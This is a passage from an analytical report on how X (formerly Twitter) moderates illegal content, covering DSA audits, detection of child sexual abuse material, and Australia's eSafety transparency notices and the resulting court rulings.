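The best comparison from before the sale comes from the EU's code of conduct on hate speech. Under the code, organisations across Europe reported posts they considered illegal and counted how many the platforms removed. Twitter removed about half in 2021 and about 45% in spring 2022. The 40% for 2024 is slightly lower, but it covers legal notices, which anyone can file, while experienced organisations selected the posts reported under the code. The two measures differ too much for the drop to show that X became less responsive.

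It is also hard to tell what has happened since. INACH's *Overview of the Latest DSA Transparency Reports from VLOPs* found that X's April 2025 report did not meaningfully link the number of hate speech notices to the number of posts removed. The faster reviews that Ofcom disclosed in 2026 don't show whether X made the right decisions, because a platform can answer every report within hours and still get many wrong.

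### What the auditors checked

The DSA requires large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. X hired FTI Consulting for the year to August 2024 and the accounting firm BDO for 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. Auditors can see internal records that CCDH could not, so the audits should have been the best evidence of how X handles reports.

| Duty under the DSA | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
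|---|---|---|
| Provide an easy way to report illegal content | Positive | Positive |
| Treat a clear notice as knowledge that a post is illegal | Negative | Positive |
| Tell the reporter what X decided | Positive | Not tested |
| Decide notices promptly, carefully and objectively | No conclusion | Not tested |
| Give users a statement of reasons | Mostly positive with comments | Positive |
| Handle appeals fairly and promptly | Positive with comments | Positive |
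| Have qualified staff supervise appeals | Positive | Positive |

Neither auditor tested whether X decides notices promptly, carefully and objectively, the duty that matters most to someone reporting a post. FTI asked for a list and samples of the internal policies moderators use to review reported posts. X refused, saying the policies were legally privileged. FTI wrote that the process X described seemed to meet the requirement, but that it had no evidence to check this. A year later, BDO did not test the duty because the European Commission was already investigating X over it.

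#### Why the auditors disagreed about clear notices

FTI and BDO reached opposite conclusions on clear notices because they tested different things. FTI found that after X confirms a post is illegal in one EU country, X does not check whether the post is illegal in others. BDO checked whether X's form collects enough information for a moderator to recognise an illegal post.

FTI argued that a post known to be illegal in one member state is probably illegal in the rest. That is often true of death threats, but speech laws differ between countries, and automatic removal across the EU could suppress posts that are legal in most member states. FTI acknowledged that its recommendation could conflict with other parts of the DSA and asked the Commission for guidance. FTI's negative finding is therefore weaker evidence against X than it first appears.

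#### Statements of reasons

FTI reviewed templates and a limited number of real notices, and found that X gave users the required reasons as soon as it made a decision, with exceptions mainly for advertisers. But an Amsterdam judge found that X had breached this duty towards Mekić, whose account it restricted during the period FTI audited.

Both findings can be correct. An auditor who reads the notices X sent will learn whether they are complete, but will not find the users who got none. To find those users, the auditor would need to sample X's internal log of restrictions and check whether each one has a matching notice. BDO also examined templates and notices that X had sent, and gave X a positive conclusion.

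#### Appeals

X's median reply time of about six minutes in Germany raised doubts about whether people really decide appeals, but the auditors provide some evidence that they do. According to FTI, a moderator reviews each appeal and at least one colleague confirms the decision. Moderators discuss overturned cases at weekly meetings. BDO inspected records from X's complaints system and concluded that a qualified member of staff had made each decision.

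That makes it less likely that software was answering appeals alone. Staff could still have been approving suggested answers in seconds, and neither auditor reported how long the reviews took. BDO's appendix on sampling describes its types of test but gives no sample sizes, so readers can't tell how many appeals BDO checked.

FTI also found that X sent appeals from high-profile accounts to different reviewers. X again cited privilege when FTI asked for the reviewers' policies, so FTI could not confirm that those users were treated the same as everyone else. FTI also noted exemptions or extra review steps for accounts with more than 25,000 followers and for those with gold or grey badges.

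In the same section, FTI wrote that "minimal autodetection of violative content is conducted". This seems to conflict with X's figures, in which software alone made 40% of removals in the EU and nearly all suspensions. FTI may have meant illegal content, which X says it does not act against on its own initiative. If not, either FTI misunderstood the system it was auditing or X's figures need an explanation.

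#### X's own yardsticks

BDO sometimes tested X against generous definitions and benchmarks. For example, the DSA requires X to confirm "without undue delay" that it has received a notice, and BDO took this to mean within seven days. X must also enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". BDO defined that as following X's own policies, so X could pass even if those policies were bad.

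The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, after a warning. BDO looked for such suspensions and found none in ten months, although X had acted on more than 53,000 notices about illegal speech in the six months to September 2024. X may have suspended repeat offenders under its own rules instead. BDO rated X "positive with comments" because X had a process, even though there was no case to show whether it worked.

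Trusted flaggers are organisations that a national regulator has recognised as experts in finding illegal content, and platforms must deal with their notices first. In 2024 FTI found that X's help pages directed trusted flaggers to the wrong submission site, and that X prioritised their reports only if they labelled them by hand. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, alleged in a March 2025 complaint that X was sending trusted flaggers to a form that did not work in any EU language except English. BDO, whose audit covered that month, concluded that X gave these notices priority and decided them without undue delay.

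If EDRi was right, BDO may have examined only notices that reached X. A flagger who gave up on a broken form would leave no notice for an auditor to inspect. Outside tests can reveal such failures because the testers send the reports themselves.

### Two "negative" audits with different meanings

FTI and BDO both gave X an overall "negative" opinion. FTI did so because it found X in breach of several duties, and under EU rules a single breach is enough for a negative opinion. Besides its finding on clear notices, FTI faulted X's transparency reports for leaving out error rates and the safeguards on automation. X's next report, in October 2024, included figures on appeals as a measure of possible errors, so the audit may have had some effect.

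BDO's overall opinion was negative because it lacked evidence on important duties, not because it found X in breach of any. Of the 75 requirements it considered, 51 received a "positive" or a "positive with comments". Another 14 had no cases to test, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes. The Commission was investigating the remaining ten, and BDO said it could not test them properly without knowing the evidence and standards behind the investigation. BDO wrote that its overall opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

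Two of the ten requirements concern user reports. X must decide on users' notices properly and tell the users what it decided. The other requirements cover deceptive design, risks to society, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, argued that X had replaced FTI, a critical auditor, with BDO, which it could expect to withhold judgement. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to reach conclusions on duties the Commission is investigating. FTI does not follow that advice, and in 2024 it was the only auditor to give a platform negative conclusions on how it managed risks to society. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

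The timing makes Albert's explanation of why X switched auditors plausible, but doesn't prove it. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so to keep auditors independent. Audits also became more favourable elsewhere. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that the share of negative opinions across platforms fell from 11% to 6% in the second year.

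X's response to the first audit is stronger evidence that it resisted scrutiny. FTI had told X to assess whether its policy of leaving posts up with limited reach creates risks as well as reducing them. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. According to Albert, it cited the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The investigation also gave BDO a reason not to examine X's practices.

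### The Commission's unfinished case

The Commission opened its proceedings against X in December 2023. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it announced preliminary findings on deceptive design, advertising records and data access in July 2024, but was still investigating the spread of illegal content and information manipulation. The €120 million fine of December 2025 did not cover illegal content either. Albert attributed the slow pace of such cases partly to the law's complexity and partly to the expected backlash from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

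The Commission's investigation of illegal content on X was still open in February 2026, and the compliance plan of July 2026 does not resolve whether X handles notices properly. The Commission is better placed than either auditor to find out, because it can demand internal documents. It could ask for the review policies that X withheld from FTI and compare them with a sample of X's decisions.

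## How well does X detect child sexual abuse material?

X's software should handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM) better than any other kind of violation, because much CSAM consists of copies of images that investigators have already identified. Software can recognise a copy without interpreting irony, slang or local politics. X's appeal figures suggest that its software rarely suspends the wrong person for CSAM. But some known images still get through. Researchers found dozens in 2023, and the New York Times found known material again in 2026.

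### How hash lists work

X's software checks uploads against shared lists compiled outside the company. An analyst at a police force or child protection organisation confirms that an image shows abuse, and the organisation adds the image's hash to a list. Platforms receive the hashes without the images.

X gets its hashes from NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse, and from police, other organisations and other platforms. X wrote in its 2025 risk assessment that it also scans media in unencrypted direct messages.

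Two hashes can count as a match without being identical, so someone has to decide how much they may differ. A strict limit misses more edited copies, but loosening it can cause harmless pictures to match.

A new image isn't added to the shared hash lists until an analyst has seen it. IWF (2026), a British charity that searches for abuse images, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. X says it now creates its own hashes of material it has detected, so it can block copies before the shared lists include them. But a classifier, moderator or user still has to find the first copy.

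Hash matching also cannot detect a post that only advertises abuse material and links to another site. In Stanford Law School's *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that companies such as Meta build large-scale systems around known threats, like older men who message many young users. He said those systems did not fit teenagers who advertised images of themselves. When a platform blocked a hashtag, a version with one character changed could stay up for weeks. Thiel wanted more people to look for such changes by hand.

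### What X says it catches

According to Yaccarino, X suspended 2.3 million accounts for child sexual exploitation in 2022 and 12.4 million in 2023. X's EU figures for April to September 2024 also show how it found such accounts.

| How X found and suspended the account | All EU countries | France |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it and suspended it | 149,059 | 32,782 |
| X found it and a person decided | 4,677 | 1,064 |
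| A user reported it and a person decided | 836 | 211 |

X therefore found 99.5% of these accounts before any user report, compared with about 90% before the sale. (Elsewhere in the same report, X gives a slightly higher total of 159,011 suspensions.) Like Twitter's older percentages for abuse, the 99.5% leaves out everything nobody found. It is also a weak test because people who go looking for this material are unlikely to report it.

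Users probably found more CSAM than the table suggests, because X counts notices of illegal content separately. EU users sent X 21,779 notices about the protection of minors in those six months, and X deleted or blocked posts in about 13,500 cases, or 62%. The category covers more than CSAM, and several people may have reported the same post. But if a tenth of the 13,500 cases involved CSAM, they would outnumber the 836 suspensions that X attributes to user reports.

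#### Reports to NCMEC

US law requires platforms to report to NCMEC any child sexual abuse material they know about, as Senator Marsha Blackburn reminded X in a letter (Blackburn, 2025). Like other platforms, X automated some of these reports. According to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, platforms send many of them without human review, typically after a hash match.

X suspends far more accounts for child abuse content than it files reports. Ars Technica's *Twitter only reported 2% of accounts suspended for child abuse content* (2023) drew attention to the gap in February 2023, the month of X's first automated report. Over the whole year, X filed 850,000 reports and suspended 12.4 million accounts. The number of reports was about 7% of the number of suspensions, although one report can concern more than one account.

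Much of the remaining 93% may be people X had nothing to report about, because X also suspends people for engaging with abuse material, such as by liking a post or advertising a link. In that case, most of the 12.4 million suspensions were not for posting abuse images. X may instead have failed to report many people it should have. X's totals don't give the reason for each suspension, so they can't show how much each explanation accounts for.

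A US lawsuit that began when the company was still called Twitter may test part of this duty. Robertson reports in *X could face liability for failing to stop CSAM* that an appeals court let two claims go ahead: that the company failed to report known material, and that it designed a poor system for users to flag it. The court dismissed other claims under Section 230. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which the campaign group NCOSE complained about in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Child Exploitation Case Against Twitter (X)* (2026).

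### Known images that Twitter missed

In early 2023, The New York Times tested Twitter with a program it wrote to look for abuse images without displaying them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection compared the results with its database of known material. Lloyd Richardson, the centre's technology director, said that the volume they found "with a minimal amount of effort" was "quite significant", according to Techdirt's *Pretty Much Every Expert Agrees*.

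*Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (Thiel, DiResta and Stamos, 2023) describes a Stanford Internet Observatory investigation of accounts whose owners, apparently teenagers, sold sexual images of themselves. The researchers ran images from Twitter through PhotoDNA without saving them, and sent the matches to NCMEC. Between 12 March and 20 May 2023, they found more than 40 known CSAM images in about 100,000 tweets.

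Thiel said blocking such images was "one of the most basic things you can do". Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023) reports that the researchers had no contacts left on Twitter's safety team, so they asked an intermediary to arrange a briefing. The problem appeared to be fixed by 20 May.

The researchers did not look at the pictures, so some of the 40 matches could have been false. But Twitter fixed the problem, which suggests that at least some were real. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* calls the problem an "apparent and now resolved regression", meaning that a safeguard had stopped working.

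Forty images in 100,000 tweets is one in 2,500, but that rate does not apply to Twitter as a whole. The researchers were studying networks that sold abuse material, so the tweets they collected were probably far from a random sample. The test also can't show what share of known images Twitter's software caught, because nobody outside Twitter knows how many it blocked in the same weeks. Although Twitter had the scanning fault, the researchers considered Instagram the more important platform for these networks.

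Alex Stamos, one of the researchers, thought that a service had broken and that nobody was watching the dashboard that would have shown it, and he connected this with Musk's staff cuts. Twitter had lost 80% of its safety engineers by the end of May, which fits his explanation, but he was judging from outside the company. The published staff figures don't show how many of those engineers had maintained the scanner.

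Twitter cut off the researchers' access to its data after the fix, so they couldn't repeat the test. The most recent evidence comes from another experiment, which the New York Times ran in 2026. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the experiment found users still sharing abuse material on X, including some that the authorities had already flagged. Hutchinson gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether the scanner had failed again or had missed a few edited copies. Either way, X had not fully solved the easiest part of the problem, detecting known material, more than three years after the 2023 fix.

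### The end of the Thorn contract

Thorn is a non-profit in California that supplies detection software to technology companies. More than 86 of them used its product Safer in 2025, according to Thorn's *2025 impact report*. Twitter relied on Thorn's software too. But the New York Times reported in early 2023 that Twitter had not paid Thorn since Musk took over and had stopped sending information that Thorn used to improve the software.

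X's relationship with Thorn seemed to have recovered when an X representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company had recently announced a partnership with Thorn "to enhance our detection capability", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In June 2025, Thorn told NBC News that it had ended the contract because X had stopped paying its invoices. Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster* reported that X said it was moving to its own technology.

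Both accounts can be true, since X may have planned to replace Thorn and also stopped paying it. X did not necessarily lose its hash lists when it lost Thorn, because it gets hashes from NCMEC and others. X also says it has improved its own matching system and joined a program in which platforms share signals about offenders. But it has not published a test comparing its tools with Thorn's, so there is no evidence that the change made detection better or worse.

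### Advertisements from disposable accounts

NBC News also reviewed hashtags associated with CSAM in June 2025. In a passage quoted in NCOSE's *X Must Confront Child Sexual Abuse Material on Platform* (2025), it described fewer than a dozen posts an hour around the time Musk took over and "a torrent" by 2025, with some apparently automated accounts posting several times a minute. The posts advertised abuse material for sale, according to Faithwire's *Inside the Fight Against Elon Musk's X and the Vile Child Content* (2025). Scanning for known images would miss any posts that contained only text and a link.

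X could have caught many of these posts by other means, since they used known hashtags. Twitter had the same problem soon after the sale, when NBC News found dozens of users posting hundreds of tweets a day under hashtags used to trade CSAM. Twitter blocked the hashtags only after NBC's report, according to The Daily Wire's *Hashtags Promoting Child Sex Abuse Material On Twitter Blocked Following Investigative Report*.

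Nazari, De Sessa and Haglund (2025) give the most detailed account of such a network in *X-ploitation*, published by the campaign group Alliance4Europe. In July 2025 they found more than 150 accounts in three days, all posting abuse videos with links to other sites. X suspended most of them within hours, but new accounts replaced them immediately, and a new post appeared under one hashtag every one to ten minutes.

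X acted on the accounts but did not block the links, so an operator who lost an account could open another and advertise the same site. The researchers needed a minute and a half to create an account by hand with a temporary email address. Other accounts in the network posted automated comments under the videos. X flagged the comments as spam, but the videos still rose to the top of the search results, apparently because of the comments. One post went from 26 views to 1,600 in five minutes.

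The accounts often posted the same videos in waves, so once X had removed the first copy of a video, it could have added the hash and blocked the rest. The network may have edited each copy enough to avoid a match, or X may not have added the hashes quickly enough.

In late July, X began removing posts faster and clearing out the hashtags, which reduced the number of posts but did not stop them. X also put some of the videos behind an age check, which makes sense for legal pornography but not for material that is illegal for adults too. By 6 August, the researchers could see the videos again from an account that had passed the check.

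### Why suspensions don't measure success

Suppose a seller always keeps 20 accounts online and replaces each one as soon as X suspends it. If X takes six hours to find an account, it will suspend 80 a day. If X cuts that to three hours, it will suspend 160 a day, but 20 accounts will still be online. If X blocks the seller's links and makes it hard to open accounts in bulk, the seller may give up. Suspensions would then fall to zero, even though this would be X's most effective response.

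Suspensions can also rise while detection is failing. In 2023, the year of the scanning fault, X suspended more than five times as many accounts for child sexual exploitation as in 2022.

X's risk assessment relies on user reports, another unreliable measure. X judged the reach of CSAM to be moderate because users reported it less often than other violations. It rated the remaining risk as low, below hate speech (medium) and terrorist content (high). The assessment covers the year to June 2025, which includes NBC's report and the first weeks of the network that Nazari and colleagues described. X wrote that "no particular incident or external circumstance" had changed the risk that year.

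Stamos criticised Meta for a similar argument in 2023, after the company said that fewer than one in 10,000 of the posts users viewed contained child exploitation. He argued that counting how often ordinary users see something makes sense for hate speech, because the aim is to keep it away from people who don't want to see it. But sellers and buyers of abuse material seek each other out, so they can do great harm without anyone else seeing or reporting a post.

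Repeated tests like Stanford's would be more useful. If X gave independent researchers a random sample of public posts each month, they could count the known images that got through and measure how long each one stayed up. With X's count of the known images it blocked, they could also estimate the share of known images that X catches. These tests would not cover new material, but they would quickly show if the scanner broke again.

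### When the software suspends the wrong person

A false match under this rule harms the user more than almost any other mistake X can make. X says it suspends users immediately and permanently in most cases. It may also report them to NCMEC, which passes reports to police around the world. When the whole process is automated, an innocent person could come under investigation before anyone at X looks at the picture. Danny Mekić feared such a report after X's software restricted his account.

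Even a very accurate scanner can make mistakes at X's scale. If users uploaded 100 million harmless pictures a day and the software wrongly matched one in ten million, X would accuse ten innocent people a day, or 3,650 a year. X says it filters out false hash matches, but it does not explain how well the filter works in the public version of its risk assessment.

X's appeal figures for April to September 2024 are reassuring at first sight.

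| Language | Automated suspensions appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 10,000 automated suspensions | Successful appeals against human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.1% | 0.5% | 13 | 3.5% |
| French | 66.8% | 0.6% | 40 | 6.2% |
| German | 70.1% | 0.4% | 28 | 4.2% |

Appeals against the software's decisions succeeded far less often than appeals against human decisions, the reverse of the pattern for hateful conduct. This may be because the software handles exact copies and leaves the doubtful cases to people. But staff may also be more reluctant to overrule a hash match than a colleague's judgement.

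These appeal rates are much higher than those for automated spam suspensions, which were only 7.0% in French and 4.5% in German. Someone whom X has permanently banned for child exploitation has little to lose by appealing, whether guilty or innocent. Some people may also have appealed more than once, so the share of users who appealed could be lower than two thirds. The English rate may be lower because bots run more of the accounts, which would also explain the very low appeal rate for English spam suspensions.

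Because so many people appealed, these figures are better evidence of errors than the appeals over hateful posts. If X decided every appeal correctly, and users who didn't appeal were no more likely to be innocent than those who did, between 0.4% and 0.6% of the automated suspensions in French were wrong. Across the three languages, the range is about 0.1% to 0.6%. At those rates, X would have wrongly suspended roughly 200 to 900 people in six months, out of 149,059 automated suspensions in the EU.

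The estimate depends on X's reviewers being right, and some mistakes are hard for them to see. If a shared list wrongly includes a harmless picture, a reviewer who looks at the picture can correct the error, but one who only confirms the match cannot. Hacked accounts are even harder to recognize. Nazari and colleagues found that some accounts in the network seemed to belong to ordinary users who had stopped posting years earlier, and some still had profile pictures of real people. If an account was hacked, the match is correct and X is right to lock the account, but a report to NCMEC could lead the police to the victim of the hack.

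X could reduce this risk without leaving the material online. Its software could suspend the account at once, and a trained agent could check the file and the account's recent logins before X sent the report. The 50,000 or so fully automated reports that Yaccarino described come to about 137 a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take fewer than twelve hours of work a day in total, shared among about 200 trained agents. Each report would be slightly delayed, and the agents would see more abuse images.

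## What did Australia's regulator force X to disclose?

In February 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered Twitter to explain how it detected child sexual abuse material. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, sent two more transparency notices over the next 13 months.

| Date of notice | Subject | The company's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2023 | Child sexual abuse material | Answered on time but incompletely, and supplied more by 5 May 2023 | A$650,000 penalty in May 2026 |
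| 21 June 2023 | Online hate | Answered after two extensions, and corrected or added to its answers in October 2023 | Published finding of non-compliance, no fine |
| 19 March 2024 | Terrorist and violent extremist material | Challenged the notice in a tribunal | No answers from X in the regulator's March 2025 report |

### How the power works

The Online Safety Act sets basic expectations for platforms, such as taking reasonable steps to keep users safe and running a complaints system. The Commissioner can order a company to report on how far it has met them, in a "manner and form" that she chooses. In practice she sends a questionnaire, which the company has at least 28 days to answer. She can ask for one report or a series, and her office, eSafety, can publish summaries of the answers, as its *Responses to transparency notices* explains.

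A company must answer "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so", so it doesn't break the law by leaving out a figure it doesn't have. The penalty is for failing to answer, not for poor safety, so a platform that truthfully replied that it scanned nothing would have complied with the notice.

If a company does not comply, the Commissioner can publish a formal notification, which has no other legal effect. An authorised officer can also issue an infringement notice, a fine that the company can pay within 28 days without admitting anything. The Commissioner can also ask the Federal Court to impose a penalty, and she has used all three measures against X.

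### The February 2023 notice: 14 of 31 questions

The first notice covered 24 January 2022 to 31 January 2023, about nine months under Twitter's old management and three under Musk. But most of its 31 questions were about the present, so the answers mainly describe Twitter in March 2023 and contain little about what changed.

Twitter replied on 29 March, the last day allowed, and its lawyers wrote that some data was unavailable. In eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023), the Commissioner identified 14 questions that the company had not properly answered, some of which it had left blank. When the company sent more answers on 5 May, she concluded from many of them that it had held the information all along.

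Twitter did not disclose how long it typically took to respond to user reports of child sexual exploitation, and neither did Google. TikTok gave a median of five minutes for public content, Twitch eight minutes and Discord 13 hours for direct messages, according to the regulator's announcement on Medianet (2023). Ella Irwin had claimed three months earlier that automation was making Twitter faster at this kind of work, and median response times from before and after the sale would have directly tested her claim.

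#### The livestreaming answer

The Commissioner also asked whether Twitter had measures to detect livestreamed child abuse. The company replied that it no longer offered livestreaming because it had discontinued Periscope, its separate app for live broadcasts. But any user could still broadcast live from the Twitter app.

Her office told X on 6 April that it thought the answer was wrong. X admitted this only on 20 October, after eSafety had published a summary of the answers, and blamed "an inadvertent error". eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations X Corp. amendment to notice response regarding livestreaming* (2024) gives the corrected answer, in which X said it did have measures, including classifiers for video and an internal tool that let moderators check and control live broadcasts.

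X said in its revised answer that human moderators reviewed every case of suspected child exploitation that these tools flagged in live video. X therefore handled live video, which has no hash on any list, differently from known images, for which software could suspend an account on its own.

X's first answer was probably a mistake rather than a lie. Anyone with the app could disprove it, and the truth, that X had detection tools, was hardly worse for the company. But X did not correct the mistake for more than six months after the regulator pointed it out.

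### Did Twitter's duty to answer pass to X Corp?

On 3 October 2023 X received an infringement notice for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of the 37 days between the deadline and its fuller answers. X asked the Commissioner to withdraw the fine or reduce it to A$16,500, the amount for one day. She refused, and on 10 November X went to court, arguing for the first time that it had never been obliged to answer.

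Twitter, Inc., a Delaware company, received the notice in February. On 15 March, two weeks before the deadline, it merged into X Corp, a Nevada company, and ceased to exist. X argued that the "person" who must comply with a notice must be the company that received it. Twitter, Inc. could no longer comply, and X Corp had not received a notice.

X had not taken this position earlier. Its lawyers told the Commissioner in April 2023 that all of Twitter's liabilities had passed to X Corp. In October X acknowledged that it had to comply with such notices and insisted that it had done so as far as it could.

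Justice Michael Wheelahan, in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024), ruled against X in four steps:

1. An Australian court has to look to foreign law to establish what a foreign company is and which obligations it has taken on.
2. An Australian statute directs the court to the law of the place where the company is incorporated, which for X Corp is Nevada.
3. Nevada law provides that the company surviving a merger has "all of the liabilities" of the other.
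4. "Liabilities" is a broad enough word to include a duty to answer a regulator, as well as debts.

The last step mattered most. Delaware law expressly transfers "duties" in a merger, but the Nevada statute mentions only liabilities. X's expert on Nevada law pointed out that a gaming licence does not automatically pass to another company in a Nevada merger, but he had found no case or legal treatise that used this to interpret the liabilities clause.

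Under X's reading, a foreign platform could have escaped a pending notice by merging into a sister company before the deadline. X responded that the Commissioner needed to issue a new notice, as Beatty reports in *Elon Musk's X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*. The platform would then have had at least another 28 days to reply.

X also lost on two smaller points. It claimed that the Commissioner had extended its deadline to 5 May, but Wheelahan found that she had not extended the time for the original report. Her office had given X until 5 May to answer its follow-up questions. X also objected that the infringement notice did not state where the offence took place, but Wheelahan held that this omission could not have harmed X.

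The Full Court, which hears appeals from single judges of the Federal Court, dismissed X's appeal on 31 July 2025 (Sinha, *X loses appeal against Australia's online-safety regulator*, 2025). The court rejected every ground of appeal and ordered X to pay the regulator's costs (eSafety, *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*).

#### The penalty of May 2026

X then admitted breaking the law and agreed on a penalty with the Commissioner. Justice Wheelahan approved the penalty of A$650,000 (about US$465,000) on 21 May 2026 in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*. X also had to pay A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's costs.

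The court's declaration covers 14 questions, the same number the Commissioner counted in 2023. X left parts of three blank and answered the other 11 incompletely, although it could have answered more fully by the deadline.

The maximum penalty was A$687,500. Wheelahan accepted that the penalty should be slightly lower because the breach was short, it concerned the first such notice Twitter had received, and the answers took a lot of work, given the sensitivity of the information and the way the company stored its data. But he wanted a figure that a large company would not treat as "simply a cost of doing business".

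A$650,000 seems unlikely to achieve that. Less than six months earlier, the European Commission had fined X €120 million. X did pay A$139,500 more in penalty and costs than the original fine, not counting its own legal bills. Paying that fine in 2023 would also have ended the matter without an admission.

When eSafety began the penalty case in December 2023, it alleged that X had failed to answer some questions "truthfully and accurately". The agreed declaration establishes only that X withheld information it could have given, not that it lied.

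X had already supplied its answers and eSafety had published a summary, so the lawsuit did not stop the public from learning about them. The original answers remain sealed, however. X told the court that releasing them would help offenders evade its detection systems, and the Commissioner did not object. Wheelahan agreed, noting that the answers describe those systems in detail. X made a similar argument about labels on one user's account in the Mekić case in Amsterdam, but it mostly failed.

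### The June 2023 notice: what X lacked for detecting hate

X disclosed more about automation in its answers to the notice on online hate. It gave staff figures from before and after the sale, and claimed that its tools had detected 71% of the tweets it judged hateful. It also reported four gaps in its systems.

#### Direct messages

X did not use automated tools to detect hate in direct messages. It recorded only 18 violations there in seven months, while it judged 1.4 million tweets hateful over about the same period.

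The figure of 18 is almost useless as a measure of how much hate people sent and mainly reflects X's limited ability to find it. Without automated detection, X depended on recipients to report abusive messages, and many people just block the sender.

X gave users' privacy as its reason. People expect private messages to stay private, and a classifier for hateful language would have to process every message to find a few bad ones. X does scan media in unencrypted messages for known child abuse images, so it does not treat privacy as ruling out all scanning. But comparing a file's hash with a list reveals only whether the picture is on the list, whereas a text classifier has to interpret what people write to each other. The classifier's mistakes would also expose innocent private conversations to moderators. X's choice is defensible if it handles reports from recipients well.

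#### Pile-ons

X had no tool for detecting coordinated pile-ons, in which many accounts attack the same person at once. Pile-ons are hard to detect with software that scores tweets one at a time. If 500 accounts each reply to a politician that nobody wants her here, the software may correctly classify every reply as rude but within the rules. To detect the attack, it would have to count the replies each person receives and compare that number with what the person normally receives.

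The code that X published in August 2026 includes a language model that reads whole threads to find coordinated spam. A similar model could look for coordinated abuse, though it would be harder to tell an organised attack from many genuinely angry people.

#### Trusted flaggers

X also had no trusted-flagger programme for reports of hate. In December 2022, Irwin had described automatically removing content that trusted people reported, but her example was child safety. Organisations that monitor hate speech therefore had to use the same queue as everyone else, at least until the DSA gave trusted flaggers priority in the EU.

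#### Past violations

X's tools for detecting hate also did not use an account's history of violations. Twitter had told the UK Parliament in 2021 that its human reviewers might take a user's record into account, so moving decisions from reviewers to these tools could lose useful information.

The usefulness of an account's record depends on how often repeat offenders reoffend. Suppose that 10% of tweets from accounts with past violations break the rules. In 10,000 of those tweets, the earlier example classifier would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 90. About 90% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 45% for tweets in general, so X could safely automate more penalties for this group than for everyone else.

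This would also make the software more likely to penalise someone wrongly if it had done so before. X would need to remove overturned penalties from the record, and even then the record would include mistakes that nobody had appealed.

The gap was more serious because Musk had let many banned users return, with more than 62,000 accounts reinstated worldwide according to press reports. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X said it had placed none of the reinstated accounts it reported to the Commissioner under additional scrutiny, although eSafety understood X's figures to cover only Australia. Neither special monitoring nor the detection tools took account of why Twitter had banned those accounts.

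### Slower answers, but nearly the same decisions

X also gave the Commissioner figures on how it handled user reports of hate before and after the sale.

| Measure | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median response time, tweets | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Median response time, direct messages | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |
| Australian reports of hate that X upheld | 0.86% | 0.75% | −13% |

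The slowdown for tweets is about what one would expect from the staff cuts. X had 13% fewer moderators in May 2023 than in October 2022, so each would have had 15% more work if the number of reports had stayed the same. Waiting times can grow faster than workloads once a backlog forms.

The staff cuts alone do not explain why moderation of direct messages slowed by 75%. X may have given them lower priority because a public tweet can reach thousands of people, while a message usually reaches one. That would be a reasonable way to limit total harm, although the recipient of a reported message is often its target.

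Out of every 10,000 Australian reports, the number X upheld fell from 86 to 75. This is the best evidence here against the idea that moderation of hate collapsed after the sale, because the share should have dropped sharply if moderators had stopped enforcing the rule. If X received about 10,000 reports in each period, the difference could easily be chance. With 100,000 in each, it would probably reflect a real but small decline.

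However, the share was already very low when Twitter had its full staff. Either Australians were reporting huge numbers of tweets that broke no rule, or Twitter was wrongly rejecting good reports both before and after Musk arrived. The figures don't show which, and nobody outside the company has reviewed a sample of the rejected reports. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Twitter left up most of the reported posts in both 2021 and 2023, which suggests that wrong rejections were at least part of the reason.

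X has since reported faster handling of legal notices in the EU, but it processes those separately, so this doesn't show that it also handles ordinary reports of hate faster.

#### Two months to answer, and still 14 problems

The Commissioner gave X 28 days to answer the hate notice, then extended the deadline twice, to a total of 57 days. eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2024) records that X's answers to 14 questions were still "inaccurate, significantly incomplete or irrelevant". X sent further information on 20 October 2023, the same day it corrected its answer about livestreaming.

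This time the Commissioner imposed no fine, partly because X had tried to correct the omissions. In an internal file that was later released, eSafety (2024) noted that X had asked in November 2023 for time to seek an injunction against publication of the summary, the finding of non-compliance or both. eSafety published the summary in January 2024.

### The March 2024 notice: X's missing answers

The Commissioner sent X the third notice on 19 March 2024, requiring it to report how it dealt with terrorist and violent extremist material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued notice to X requiring report of measures addressing terror*. Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Telegram and Reddit received similar notices.

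X asked a tribunal to review the notice. It disputed whether the Commissioner could ask questions at all, and whether she could frame them around one subject, such as terrorism. The Act refers to preparing "a report", and X may have thought Parliament meant the kind of transparency report that companies already produced, which would leave X much freer to choose what to include. In a 2024 submission to the Australian government, X quoted an official explanation of the law, which stated that most large companies already produced such reports with trained staff.

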